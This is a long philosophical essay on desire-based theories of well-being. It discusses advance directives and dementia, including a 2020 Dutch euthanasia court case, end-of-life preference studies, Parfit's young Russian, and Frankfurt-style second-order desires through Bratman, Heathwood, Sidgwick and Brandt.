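The example of the sailor's boat is a good reply to Dresser's claim that serving past interests is pointless. It is a weaker reply to her concern for the patient, because looking after the boat does the dead sailor no harm, while following the directive may lead to Margo's death. And although critical interests are more important in general, it does not follow that each of them outweighs every experiential interest. A novelist may care more about her work than about all her comforts and still reasonably put off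 a day's writing to have a painful tooth removed.

### Patients who can still value things

Jaworska challenges Dworkin's assumption about what such patients have lost. She points out that his definition of autonomy combines the ability to value something with the ability to act on that value in a complicated world. Alzheimer's disease often damages these abilities at different rates. A patient in the middle stages may forget what she was doing a few minutes ago and be unable to plan a visit to her daughter, but still believe that family matters and that helping others is good.

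Suppose this patient once valued independence above everything and asked not to be kept alive if she developed dementia. She has since lost that commitment but still values her family. Dworkin holds that her earlier instruction should govern, because she can no longer run her life by her own convictions. Jaworska argues that her remaining values should govern, and that her caregivers can do the planning she no longer can. Jaworska's view seems better here, because we don't usually think a person's values stop counting just because someone else has to carry them out.

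This doesn't settle what to do for Margo, who might enjoy music without valuing it in Jaworska's sense. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin has a less demanding standard. She thinks the ability to control one's own experience by making choices is an important part of autonomy, so a patient who can still choose and prefer things has a claim to have her present will respected. A defender of Dworkin can reply that choosing between two songs matters much less than deciding what one's life is for.

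In her encyclopedia entry, Jaworska also argues that a patient's interest in surviving can outweigh her earlier wishes even if she no longer has any values. A period of dementia can do only limited damage to the story of an otherwise successful life, whereas the patient's survival is at stake now. This is a strong reason to give Margo the tablets, but its strength depends on how much she benefits from being alive. It would be weaker if she were frightened for most of the day.

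### Parfit's young Russian

Dementia makes it hard to tell why an earlier self should have any authority, because the later self is both different and impaired. *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) describes a case in which the later self is different but not impaired. A young nineteenth-century Russian socialist will inherit large estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks for her consent, as he does in middle age, and tells her to regard the man who asks as only his later self.

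One reason to hold someone to an earlier decision is that he judged better when he made it. A smoker may ask a friend never to give him cigarettes, even if he begs for them, and Odysseus had himself tied to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens. In both cases, the person isn't thinking clearly when he makes the later request. Parfit stipulates that the middle-aged Russian thinks clearly, so his wife can't argue that he judged better when he was younger. Margo certainly understood medicine and money better before she fell ill. But she didn't yet know what it was like to live contentedly with dementia, and if she refused treatment because she expected to be miserable, her prediction was wrong. If she refused it because she thought such an ending would spoil her life however it felt, her contentment doesn't show that she was mistaken.

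Ownership of the whole life is a different ground for following earlier instructions. A person who has built her life around her intellect may claim the right to decide how that life ends, much as an author decides how to end a book. This claim is stronger for Margo than for the Russian. If her dementia begins at seventy and she lives to seventy-eight, the self who signed the directive has led about nine tenths of her life. The Russian signs his document with most of his adult life still ahead of him. His middle-aged self owns that life as much as his younger self did, and will have to live with the loss of the land.

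The wife's promise gives her a different kind of reason, which concerns what she owes her husband rather than what is good for him. Normally a person of sound mind can release others from promises they have made to him. Parfit suggests that the wife may still feel bound, because she made her promise to the young man she married, and that self no longer exists to release her. If Margo's daughter had promised to refuse the tablets, she might feel bound too. But a doctor who met Margo last week has promised nothing, and the daughter's promise wouldn't make dying of pneumonia any better for her mother. A desire theorist asking what is good for Margo therefore has to rely on Margo's judgement or her ownership of her life.

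Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that Parfit divides lives into selves only where it suits him. If one self cannot make promises on behalf of another, the young man had no right to give away land that his later self would inherit. The wife has presumably changed over twenty years too, so she may be a later self who never made the promise. She may not even be his wife, since an earlier self took the marriage vows. Beck adds that the husband has lost his socialism but not all his memories and traits, so he should keep at least some power to release her. These absurd consequences suggest that losing one's ideals is not enough, by itself, to end one self and begin another.

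### Whether Margo is still the same person

Dementia might change a patient so much that she becomes a different person. Parfit compares a person to a nation, whose survival consists in continuities that can weaken by degrees. A person is connected to her earlier self when, for example, she remembers an experience, carries out an intention or keeps a character trait. If Margo has few of these connections to the woman who signed the directive, one might say that the woman has gone and somebody else is living in her body. Dresser uses this idea to argue against directives, since it would mean that doctors were letting a patient die on a stranger's instructions.

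It would also give desire theorists an easy answer to the instability problem. The signer's desires would determine what was good for the signer, and Margo's desires would determine what was good for Margo, so the two sets of desires would never conflict over the same person's good.

Philosophers disagree about whether dementia has this effect. David DeGrazia argues that even if a patient has lost the capacities that make someone a person, it doesn't follow that she has ceased to exist, because human beings may essentially be conscious minds of a simpler kind, which can survive the loss. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock accept that a new individual might replace the old one, but still let the directive govern if the new individual is not a person. They think the signer has something like a property right in her successor, comparable to a right to decide what happens to her corpse. But the successor,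 unlike a corpse, is conscious and can enjoy things, and it is hard to see why anyone should own such a being.

Jeff McMahan treats the earlier and later patient as one individual, but holds that people's special concern for their own past and future should weaken as their psychological connections to those times weaken. He still sides with the earlier self over the contented patient, because the earlier self's interests belong to the longer and more unified part of the life. He also assumes that a severely demented patient has no strong interest in living on, and Margo's cheerfulness is a reason to doubt this.

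The claim that a different person has replaced Margo also fits badly with why people write directives. A woman who dreads dementia usually dreads going through it herself. If a stranger were going to take her place, she would have reason to fear her own disappearance, but not the humiliation of being washed and fed. Even if severe dementia sometimes ends a person's existence, this would solve the instability problem only in the most extreme cases. It would not help with the philosopher who becomes a fiddler, since he will still remember Oxford and his relatives will have no doubt about who he is.

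### How often patients change their minds

Much of this argument assumes that people hold steady views about their treatment until illness takes those views away, but the evidence for this is mixed. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 59 articles on studies that had questioned patients more than once. In 17 of the 24 articles with enough data to calculate stability, more than 70 per cent of preferences stayed the same. Preferences to forgo a treatment were generally more stable than preferences to receive one, and people who had planned their care in advance changed their preferences less. Older adults without a serious illness changed theirs more than seriously ill patients did. This is a problem for directives like Margo's, which people write while they are still fairly well.

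A newer review, *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025), reached a less reassuring conclusion. It covered 25 studies published since 2014, with 5,711 patients. In 10 of the studies, more than half the patients changed a goal or preference at least once. Some changes were associated with depression, hopelessness or distress, and others with a recent hospital stay or a poor understanding of the illness.

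The two reviews conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Suppose a patient states five preferences and later changes one. Four fifths of her preferences are stable, but Murali and colleagues would count her among those who changed. Their measure also rises with the number of interviews. If patients have a 10 per cent chance of giving a new answer at each repeat interview, 10 per cent will have changed after one and about 47 per cent (1 − 0.9⁶) after six.

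Among the 15 better studies, the share of patients whose preferences changed was about 7 percentage points higher for each additional interview, but showed no detectable link to the total length of follow-up. If patients' preferences had drifted steadily, longer studies should have found more change. The result looks more like wavering, or noise in the answers, although 15 studies are too few to be sure.

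Murali and colleagues recommend preparing patients and families to make decisions when the time comes, instead of relying on documents written earlier. This is sensible for a cancer patient who can still say what she wants, but Margo can't take part in such a decision. The studies relied on what patients could report, so their figures don't show how patients' wishes change as dementia develops. They do show that the signer may have been less settled than her document suggests. A directive she renewed every year for a decade would be much better evidence of her values than one she signed in the month after a frightening diagnosis.

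### A Dutch doctor and a sedative in the coffee

In 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled on a case in which a patient's later words and movements seemed to contradict her directive. According to Buijsen (2022), *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands*, the patient was a 74-year-old woman whose mother had spent many years in a nursing home with dementia. Soon after her own Alzheimer's diagnosis, she wrote a directive asking for euthanasia when she could no longer live at home with her husband but was still somewhat competent. About a year before her death she changed this to "when I consider the time right". She told her general practitioner several times that she wanted euthanasia if she had to go into a nursing home. At home she often said that she wanted to die, always adding "but not now".

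When she did move into a nursing home, her husband asked the geriatrician there to carry out the directive. One doctor found the woman cheerful when he saw her, but she was suffering because she missed her husband. According to the medical record quoted by Pans (2022), when someone asked her whether she minded having dementia, she did not recognise the word. She said that her memory had been poor but was now better. Asked if she would rather be dead, she said yes, if she became ill, but not yet.

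The geriatrician consulted two independent doctors and decided to go ahead. After discussing it with the woman's husband and daughter, she put a sedative in the woman's coffee without telling her. The woman drew back when the geriatrician inserted a drip, and she woke and tried to sit up while the lethal drug was going in. Her relatives helped hold her down while the geriatrician gave her the rest of the drug.

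The euthanasia review committee found that the doctor had not met the legal requirements, because the two versions of the directive conflicted and the doctor should have stopped when the woman resisted. A disciplinary board reprimanded the doctor, and an appeal board reduced the reprimand to a warning. Prosecutors then brought the first criminal case against a doctor under the euthanasia law of 2002. The District Court in The Hague found that she had acted with due care. It held that she did not have to ask the woman whether she still wanted to die, since a directive would be useless if a patient had to confirm it after losing the capacity to do so.

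The Dutch Supreme Court (2020) upheld this decision. It ruled that a doctor may act on a written request from a patient with advanced dementia, and may interpret it in light of what else the doctor knows about the patient's intentions. The patient must have asked specifically for euthanasia if she developed advanced dementia, and must be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. The court also set aside the disciplinary warning. But the court's *Physician permitted to grant a written request for euthanasia* explains that the procurator general brought both appeals only to clarify the law, so the rulings changed nothing for the people involved.

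The court held that once a patient can no longer form a will about euthanasia, a doctor need not treat her objections as a withdrawal of her request. But her words and behaviour can still prevent euthanasia if they show that her condition is not the one she described. If she wrote that she could not bear to live in a nursing home and is plainly happy there, the doctor may not proceed. The directive is necessary but not sufficient, which gives her earlier wishes less authority than Dworkin does. Margo's refusal of antibiotics differs in kind from a request for a lethal injection. But if she had requested one, a Dutch doctor could not have given it while she was cheerful and free of unbearable suffering.

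The woman's "not yet" is harder to interpret than either side in the case allowed. A theorist who counts actual desires would take it as a present wish to live, and it might be one. But she said that she would want to die if she became ill, and she didn't know that she was ill. Her old preference may have survived while her beliefs about her condition changed, just as someone can still want healthy teeth after she stops believing in fluoride. Against this reading, the woman says repeatedly in other entries that Pans quotes that she wants to go on living and does not want to die. The doctor told the disciplinary board that she would have gone ahead even if the woman had said no. That seems wrong on any view that gives weight to the present patient, since a clear refusal is at least some evidence of what she wants.

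Buijsen criticises the Dutch Supreme Court for relying on old parliamentary records and ignoring human rights treaties. The European Court of Human Rights recognises a person's right to decide when and how to die, but it also requires states to protect people who can't make that decision freely and with full understanding. Buijsen accepts that the Supreme Court may have read the law correctly, but he objects that it never explained how a doctor can respect this right while also meeting the duty to protect.

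### The rules since the ruling

The law has not changed on this point. The Dutch cabinet's *Verbetering van de voorlichting over het levenseinde en euthanasie* (2026), a letter to parliament of 28 September, still describes it as exempting doctors from punishment if they meet the requirements of due care. No doctor has to agree to a request. The review committees (Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie) revised their guidance after the ruling. Their *Inlegvel EuthanasieCode 2018* confirmed that a doctor may treat a written statement as the patient's request if the patient wrote it at sixteen or older, while competent, and can no longer express her will.

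Doctors rarely rely on such statements. The Dutch Ministry of Health's *Brief van de minister van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport* (2026) gives 9,958 reported cases of euthanasia for 2024 and 10,341 for 2025. According to a document from the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament, 427 of the 2024 cases involved some form of dementia, but a written request replaced an oral one in only six. In the same document, members of one party remarked that this number was small compared with the number of people who have written a directive.

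Belgium is drafting its own rules on euthanasia for people with dementia, and its governing parties disagree about what doctors should do if a patient resists, as the Dutch woman did. Under the proposal, a person could ask in advance for euthanasia once, for instance, she no longer recognises her children. The Brussels Times' *Belgian Christian Democrats ignite debate on euthenasia in advanced dementia cases* reports that the Christian Democrats want doctors to stop and discuss the case again if the patient later objects or resists, even if she has reached that point and her family believes she would have wanted to die. The socialist party Vooruit wants people who write a directive to be confident that doctors will follow it. Vooruit may not be able to give people that confidence even if its position prevails, because a geriatrician told *De Standaard* that, in surveys, 80 per cent of doctors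 would not want to perform euthanasia on a patient who seemed to be refusing it.

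## The unwilling addict: desires about desires

By the time the Dutch woman resisted the lethal injection, she could no longer weigh her resistance against her earlier request. An addict, however, often has both conflicting desires at once and knows which he would like to lose. Some desire theorists think this preference determines what is good for him. They say that when a person's desires conflict or fluctuate, he should follow the ones he wants to have.

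The idea comes from "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), by the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Frankfurt describes a man who is addicted to a drug and hates his addiction. The man craves the drug and also wants to stay off it. Both are first-order desires, since they are about what to do. But he also wants the desire to stay off the drug to be the one he acts on. When he acts on the craving instead, he can sensibly say that he took the drug against his will, although nobody made him take it.

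Two other addicts in the paper have the same craving. One is happy with it and would try to restore it if it began to fade. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no view about which of his desires should move him. He may crave the drug and also want to keep his job, but he doesn't side with either desire.

### Wanting a desire and wanting to act on it

A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand them better, but who has no wish to take the drug. The doctor has a second-order desire, but not what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. A person has a second-order volition when he wants "a certain desire to be his will" (quoted in Watson 1975, *Free Agency*), where his will is the desire that actually moves him to act. The unwilling addict has a second-order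 volition because he wants his desire to stay off the drug to be the one that moves him.

A desire theorist has to distinguish wanting to have a desire from wanting to act on it. If fulfilling a desire benefited people whenever they wanted to have that desire, a dose of the drug would benefit the doctor, even though he is determined not to take one. The theorist can avoid this result by counting only the desires a person wants to act on, or only the desires a person wants to have for their own sake. The second restriction excludes the doctor's craving because he wants it only as a means of helping his patients.

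### Parfit's offer

Frankfurt was explaining what makes someone free, and didn't claim that an addict's second-order desires determine what is good for him. But his account can easily be extended to a person's good. Scanlon remarks in *Reasons and Passions* that the unwilling addict's lack of freedom is "bad from his own point of view". Desire theorists want a person's good to reflect his point of view, so if some of his desires express it better than others, those seem to be the ones that should determine his good.

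In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit gave them a reason to take this step. He imagines offering to improve someone's life by injecting them with an addictive drug. They will then wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful, but the desire becomes agonising if it goes unfulfilled for an hour. Parfit says this is no cause for concern because he will provide ample supplies. The rest of the person's day is unchanged.

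Few people would accept the offer, but a theorist who adds up fulfilled desires seems to have to recommend it. If the person lives another forty years, or 14,600 days, and satisfies a craving of strength 9 each morning, that adds 131,400 to the total. They also wish every day, at strength 8, that they were not addicted, which subtracts 116,800 and leaves them 14,600 ahead. Weighing desires by duration doesn't obviously help, since the craving lasts as long as the wish to be free of it. But if fulfilling a desire benefits people only when they want to have that desire, the injections add nothing and the offer is a bad one. Richard Kraut, whom Heathwood quotes, thought that theorists could "easily" deal with addiction by giving special weight to second-order desires.

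Parfit preferred to count global desires, which are about a whole life or a part of it considered as a whole. A person who compares forty years with the addiction to forty years without it will probably prefer to live without it, and on Parfit's proposal the 14,600 cravings then have no weight. A global desire need not be about other desires. For example, a woman may want a life of travel without an opinion on whether she should want to travel.

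Counting only global desires causes problems in cases of self-sacrifice. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, describes a man who sees a runaway trolley heading for five workers and can save them only by diverting it onto himself. He decides that each of them matters as much as he does, and pulls the lever. He prefers the outcome in which he dies, but dying is surely not what is best for him. Adding up desires can explain why, since the man loses everything he would have gone on to want and get, but it also made the addiction look like a benefit.

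Some people also have no desires about their lives as a whole. A theorist could ask which life they would want if they had such desires, but the theory would then rely on desires they don't actually have. And global desires can change from day to day, as they did for the father deciding whether to die for his children.

### Lewis on desiring to desire

In *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), the American philosopher David Lewis based a general theory of value on second-order desires. He proposed that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. For Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it, and conditions are ideal when we have the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it.

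Lewis also used the example of an addict, who desires his euphoric daze but does not desire to desire it. He would like to desire an ordinary, sober state of mind, though he does not desire one at present. On Lewis's account, he values sobriety and not the drug. Lewis's addict can therefore value something that doesn't yet attract him, whereas Frankfurt's addict had to choose between two desires he already had.

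The requirement of imaginative acquaintance excludes second-order desires that depend on a vague or flattering picture. A man may wish he wanted a life of solitude because he associates it with wisdom. Lewis would have him imagine the long evenings and the meals alone as vividly as he can, and see whether he still wishes he wanted that life. Lewis was asking what "we" would value, but a desire theorist can adapt the test to an individual's good by asking it of one person at a time. The test works less well for the choices that worried Paul. If nobody can imagine parenthood before having a child, a childless woman can't reach Lewis's ideal conditions when she is deciding whether to have one.

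### The case for the reply

A theorist who appeals to second-order desires can condemn a craving without saying that sobriety is objectively good. An objective-list theorist can criticise Parfit's addiction because it adds nothing worthwhile to a life. A hedonist can say only that the injections are neutral. A second-order theorist can say that the addiction is bad for someone because that person doesn't want to be addicted, and can judge differently in the case of an addict who does. This preserves the anti-paternalism that attracts many people to desire theories.

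Second-order desires may also be steadier than the desires they are about. In *What is it like to be an addict?*, Flanagan recalls sincerely wanting not to use, saying so to himself, his loved ones and mental health professionals, and then using "again and again". His wish not to use was strictly a first-order desire, but someone in that position usually also wants his craving not to determine what he does. If that second-order desire persists through every relapse, it supports the same choice every day, even though his behavior changes.

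Research on addiction gives a further reason not to measure what is good for an addict by the strength of a craving. Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction between compulsion and choice*, write that the desire for the drug "takes on a life of its own" once addiction is under way. They think there is good evidence that addicts' brains differ in important ways from other people's. But they deny that this makes addicts helpless, since a person who can't control a brain system may still control how it affects his actions. A second-order desire can therefore be worth consulting even when the craving is far stronger.

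### The gambler's Friday

The reply answers the instability argument only if second-order desires are steadier, and they sometimes change along with the craving. Suppose a woman decides on Monday to stop gambling and wishes she had no urge to bet. On Friday evening, in a casino with friends, she feels the urge again and thinks she has been too hard on herself. She tells them that a person ought to enjoy a bit of risk and that she is glad to be someone who does. On Saturday she returns to Monday's view. A theorist who counts whichever second-order desires she has at the time must let her bet on Friday, because she approves of the urge then.

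Watson noticed this problem. He writes that some desires temporarily "color" a person's judgement, so that the person thinks the object worthwhile when and only when he wants it. In a cool moment, he is likely to regret having been influenced and to think he should guard against such desires. A theorist could therefore count only the second-order desires that the gambler has in cool moments. This gives the right answer about Friday and doesn't seem arbitrary, because she herself thinks casinos distort her judgement.

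Second-order desires help less when desires change slowly. Parfit's Russian was thinking clearly both when he wanted to give away his land and when he wanted to keep it, and at each age he may have been glad to have the ideals he had. The man choosing between Oxford and Sweden is in a similar position. He would want to love philosophy if he became a philosopher and the fiddle if he became a fiddler. His second-order desires would depend on his choice just as his first-order ones do, so they do not help him decide. Second-order desires help most with cravings that last an evening, which were already a fairly minor problem for desire theorists.

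### Why should the higher desire win?

Even if a second-order desire is steady, there must be some reason for it to overrule a first-order one. The addict wants the drug, wants to abstain, and wants his desire to abstain to be the one he acts on. Watson objects that this second-order desire is still only a desire, so bringing it in is "just to increase the number of contenders". The addict might not care whether his second-order desire is fulfilled, which would make him a wanton about his second-order desires. If he needs a third-order desire to give the second-order one its authority, he will need a fourth-order desire to support the third, and so on without end.

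Frankfurt anticipated the regress. He wrote that a person can identify himself "decisively" with a first-order desire, and that this commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question to ask. Watson thinks it is arbitrary to end the series just by refusing to go on. And if commitment gives a desire its authority, a person can commit himself directly to a course of action without needing a desire about his desires.

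Watson distinguishes the addict's two desires by their sources. People want some things because they think them worthwhile, and other things because of appetites and emotions that operate regardless of what they think is worthwhile. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet, yet see nothing good in doing so, not even a small good that larger considerations outweigh. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that she would describe, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as making for a good and defensible life.

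He also thinks that Frankfurt has the order of deliberation backwards. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to report a colleague's fraud. She normally begins by thinking about the people who lost money and what will happen to him, not by reviewing her own desires. If she concludes that she should report it, she will also want to overcome her reluctance, but that desire results from her conclusion.

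This seems a better description of how people make decisions, but a desire theorist can't easily adopt it. For Watson, valuing something involves thinking it is good. If what is good for the woman depends on what she thinks is good, she must have some idea of goodness in mind other than her own approval, and an objective-list theorist will say that this is what matters. Lewis avoids the difficulty by explaining valuing entirely in terms of desire, but he then has to answer Watson's question about why one desire should overrule another.

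A second-order theorist can reply that fulfilling a desire is supposed to benefit a person because it gives him something he is in favour of, and that this is doubtful when he would rather not have the desire. She doesn't have to show that higher desires always override lower ones, or that every order needs support from the next. Few people form third-order desires, so she will rarely have to rank them. Frankfurt credited "common sense and, perhaps, a saving fatigue" with keeping people from forming desires of ever higher orders.

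### Shame

People who feel ashamed of what they want sometimes have third-order desires. A man brought up to despise homosexuality may want to lose his desire for other men. Years later, he may still feel disgusted by that desire but wish he didn't. A theorist who stops at the second order has to say that a loving relationship with a man would do him no good, at least as far as that desire is concerned. If she goes on to the third order, she gets a more believable answer, but she can no longer dismiss the regress.

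Watson has a good reply for some cases of this kind. He describes a man who was brought up to think divorce is wrong and is still averse to it, although he no longer sees any reason to stay married. The aversion comes from his upbringing rather than his present judgement, so it isn't one of his values, however moral it sounds, and he can be as alienated from his conscience as from his appetites. By the same reasoning, the leftover disgust of the man who desires other men doesn't count against that desire.

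But suppose he still accepts what he learnt. Watson's example is a man who believes his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil. Someone who chooses celibacy because he finds it more fulfilling can admit he is giving something up, but this man thinks he loses nothing, and will calmly say so whenever asked. He passes Watson's test and has the second-order desire Frankfurt looks for. If his first-order desires don't count, a lifetime without sexual love is no loss to him as far as those desires are concerned, which most people will find hard to accept.

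A theorist might disqualify second-order desires that come from pressure. But parents also use pressure to teach children to be honest and to share, and many adults are glad that they want to do these things. The theorist would need to separate pressure that distorts a person's view from pressure that forms it. She can't do this by asking whether the person approves of the pressure, because the man approves of how he was brought up. She could ask whether he would keep his view if he learnt more, but then she would be correcting his desires instead of deferring to them.

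### Infants, animals and innocent whims

A baby who wants milk benefits from getting it, but she has no opinion about her desire for milk. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Frankfurt II*, a set of lecture notes, lists dogs and small children as wantons because they have no second-order volitions. Heathwood objects that the proposal excludes too much, because it would make life worthless for animals, for some people with mental disabilities, and for people who live in the moment and never think about their desires.

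A theorist can instead count every first-order desire except those the person wants to be without. The milk then benefits the baby, because she has no wish to lose her desire for it, but the drug doesn't benefit the unwilling addict, because he wants to be rid of his. This version also counts innocent whims. Hubin points out in *Desires, Whims and Values* that if people have reason to do only what fits their values, they have no reason to act on such whims. Similarly, someone who suddenly feels like whistling rarely has a second-order desire in favour of it, but she has none against it either.

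The revised version implies that Parfit's drug would benefit a wanton, because he doesn't mind craving it, but would stop benefiting him once he began to mind. A person could apparently make his life better by reflecting less, which is an awkward result. The theorist might accept it for a harmless drug. She would also have to accept that the man who blames the devil would be better off if he stopped thinking about his desires, though that may well be true. The revised version still lets shame cancel the benefits of love, so it doesn't fully answer the previous objection.

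### Wholeheartedness

Frankfurt later conceded part of Watson's criticism. According to Peeters's *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, he admitted in "Identification and Wholeheartedness" that his notion of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure". He now explained commitment as a kind of decision. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe his example of someone who checks a sum over and over. At some point she decides she has checked enough, although another check might still find a mistake. Her decision isn't arbitrary, because the earlier checks gave her reason to trust the answer. In the same way, someone who has thought about his desires can settle on one without questioning it further.

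A person is wholehearted when he is not divided about what he has settled on. Frankfurt worried from the start about people who are divided. Levine, in *freedom of the will or freedom from the will?*, gives the example of a person who wishes he were more conservative and also wishes he were more radical. If the conflict is so severe that he can't side with any of his first-order desires, Frankfurt says, it "destroys him as a person". That seems too strong for most political indecision, but a theorist who relies on second-order desires has no advice for someone whose second-order desires are evenly split.

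In later work Frankfurt also required people to be satisfied with their second-order desires, meaning that they have no inclination to change them. Peeters argues that decision and satisfaction both stop the regress but still fail to explain what makes someone a person. Satisfaction can also come from exhaustion or depression, and a person can be wholehearted about one thing at twenty-five and about the opposite at fifty. When someone decides to stop checking a sum, her decision isn't mere stubbornness, because the sum has a correct answer. A desire theorist can't defend a decision about what to want in the same way, since on her view that decision has no correct answer.

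### Bratman's policies

The American philosopher Michael Bratman looks for authority in how people organise their lives over time. People have plans as well as desires, and some plans are general policies about how to deliberate. A recovering alcoholic may have a policy of giving no weight to her desire for a drink when she decides how to spend an evening. The desire may be strong, and she may feel it every day, but she has decided that it isn't a reason to go to the pub.

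On Bratman's account, such a policy doesn't need a higher policy to support it. It has authority because it connects what she decided last year with what she does tonight, and lets her make promises for next month that her friends can rely on. For Parfit, connections of this kind unite a person's life over time. Because the policy helps make her life that of one continuing agent, it has a better claim than her thirst to represent her point of view. Bratman adds that the policy must not conflict with her other policies of the same kind.

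This answers Watson better than Frankfurt does, because it explains why the series stops where it does. But a policy can connect the parts of a life only if it lasts. If the woman changed her drinking policy every week, no policy would connect one month with the next, and on Bratman's account none would have much authority. His account therefore seems to presuppose the stability that a desire theorist hoped it would provide.

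Policies can create some of the stability they need, so the reasoning isn't simply circular. Desires come and go without anyone deciding on them, but someone who has adopted a policy normally doesn't reconsider it without a reason. The alcoholic can get through Friday by remembering that she has already thought about this, and each Friday she gets through makes the policy easier to keep. So people whose desires fluctuate can still have steady policies. But Bratman can't advise people who have no steady policies, or who, like the man with two job offers, are deciding which ones to have.

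Bratman's theory is also about which attitudes count as a person's own, so it needs a further argument to show what is good for her. The man who blames the devil may have kept to the same policy for fifty years. The policy has organized his life, but it may also have made it worse.

### Heathwood and real appeal

Heathwood thinks theorists should stop ranking desires by order. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, he is willing to count first-order and second-order, local and global, and selfish and altruistic desires. But he distinguishes two senses of "desire". In the behavioural sense, people want whatever they are disposed to try to get, while in the other sense they want only what appeals to them. Suppose someone gives up a country walk to visit and comfort a gloomy acquaintance. He wanted to visit in the behavioural sense, since he chose to freely, but he may not have wanted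 to in the second sense. Heathwood holds that only desires of the second kind, which he calls genuine attractions, affect how well a person's life goes.

He applies this to the philosopher Warren Quinn's case of a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees. The man doesn't enjoy the sound or care what is on, and he seems to gain nothing from turning the radios on. Heathwood thinks Parfit's addict is probably similar, because nothing in the description suggests that the injections appeal to him. If they don't, the addict gains nothing from 14,600 of them, and the theorist doesn't need to know whether he wants his craving. Heathwood also suggests a link with the psychologist Kent Berridge's finding that "wanting" can occur without "liking", which Berridge considers important for understanding addiction.

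If the drug does appeal to the addict, Heathwood accepts that the addiction benefits him, even if he wishes he didn't have it. He compares creating the addiction to introducing someone to a new food or hobby that they come to love. Parfit's case lacks the illness, expense and neglect of other people that make real addictions bad, so it is less clear that Parfit has harmed the addict. The comparison is imperfect, though, because someone who loses interest in a hobby can drop it, whereas the addict faces extreme pain if he misses a dose. Watson notes that a desire that causes suffering when unsatisfied gives a person a reason to get rid of it, whether by satisfying it or in some other way. Parfit's addict would have at least as much reason to want a cure as to want the next injection.

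The theory deals well with several of the objections to second-order desires. Babies and dogs find things appealing, so their lives can go well. The man who is ashamed of his desire for other men is still attracted to them, so a relationship with a man can benefit him. Any real disgust he feels also counts, in proportion to its strength, but it can't cancel the attraction merely because it is about a desire.

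Heathwood's own theory may exclude too much. He considers a being that plays chess in order to win but feels no enthusiasm for anything. He thinks winning would not be good for this being, and that people who disagree are probably imagining someone like Spock in *Star Trek*, who has feelings even if he rarely shows them. A being that truly didn't mind losing would resemble a chess computer, which he thinks gains nothing from a win either. This is fairly convincing, but human cases are less clear-cut. A depressed woman may keep working on her book although nothing about it appeals to her any more. If she finishes it while she feels this way, Heathwood's theory implies that finishing does her no good at that moment, and she may reasonably disagree.

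Appeal is not a steady guide either. Heathwood quotes David Hume's remark that the same good causes a violent passion when it is near and only a calm one when it is far away. A smoker who has decided to quit may crave cigarettes almost constantly for a month and never give in. He acts on his decision, but not smoking has no real appeal for him, so on Heathwood's theory he has a bad month, as he would say himself. But if he chose each morning by what appealed to him most, he would smoke.

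Heathwood can still advise him to quit, because the theory adds up a person's attractions over the rest of his life, and decades of health will probably bring him more of what appeals to him than a month of smoking would. The total doesn't depend on the day he works it out. But he has to estimate what will appeal to him in later life, and the estimate depends on how long he will live. Heathwood accepts that if the man were to die of an unrelated aneurysm at the end of the month, he would be better off smoking.

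## Reluctance to leave Harvard: desires corrected by facts

Heathwood describes a smoker who quits without knowing that an aneurysm will kill him at the end of the month. If he knew, he might well prefer to keep smoking. Corrective theorists hope that much of the variation in what people want comes from ignorance and error, and would disappear once people knew the facts and properly absorbed them.

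Taking in a fact is harder than knowing it. Sidgwick described a man who drinks champagne knowing it will disagree with him. He explained that the bad effects are "fore-seen" but not "fore-felt", so the thought of them does little to weaken the man's desire for another glass. Sidgwick therefore asked for a forecast that was perfect in feeling as well as in thought.

Sidgwick also saw that a person's conduct can change what he wants. Some ways of living leave people content with less than they could have had, and Sidgwick thought a man was even worse off if he never noticed this and lived "the life of a contented pig" until he died. So a man's lack of regret doesn't prove that he chose well. To allow for this, Sidgwick suggested that a man's good on the whole is what he would want now if he could accurately foresee, and fully imagine, the consequences of every course open to him.

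On this definition, the man who is thinking of getting a dog has to consult only one self, an informed version of himself as he is before he decides. But "now" refers to a different time each time he asks. If, fully informed, he would have wanted the dog in spring but his free weekends in autumn, then his good on the whole changed over the summer. Perhaps perfect foresight would prevent such changes, but that needs an argument.

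### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt replaced the perfect forecast with a procedure based on psychological research into how people gain and lose desires. He called it cognitive psychotherapy, although it involves no therapist. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that a desire is rational if it would survive the procedure or be produced by it, and irrational if it would not survive. Brandt thought philosophers could then replace "good" with "rationally desired" without losing anything important.

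The person begins with the available information. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988) describes this as the accepted science of the person's day, other factual claims supported by publicly accessible evidence, and the principles of logic. As Murphy notes, Brandt asks only for established facts, whereas Sidgwick asks for perfect information. The smoker's wish to quit may therefore pass Brandt's test but fail Sidgwick's if no doctor could have detected his aneurysm.

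Information is relevant if it would affect particular desires of the person, and not all of them at once. News of a friend's death might leave a man wanting nothing for a week, but that wouldn't make it relevant to his wish to learn Italian.

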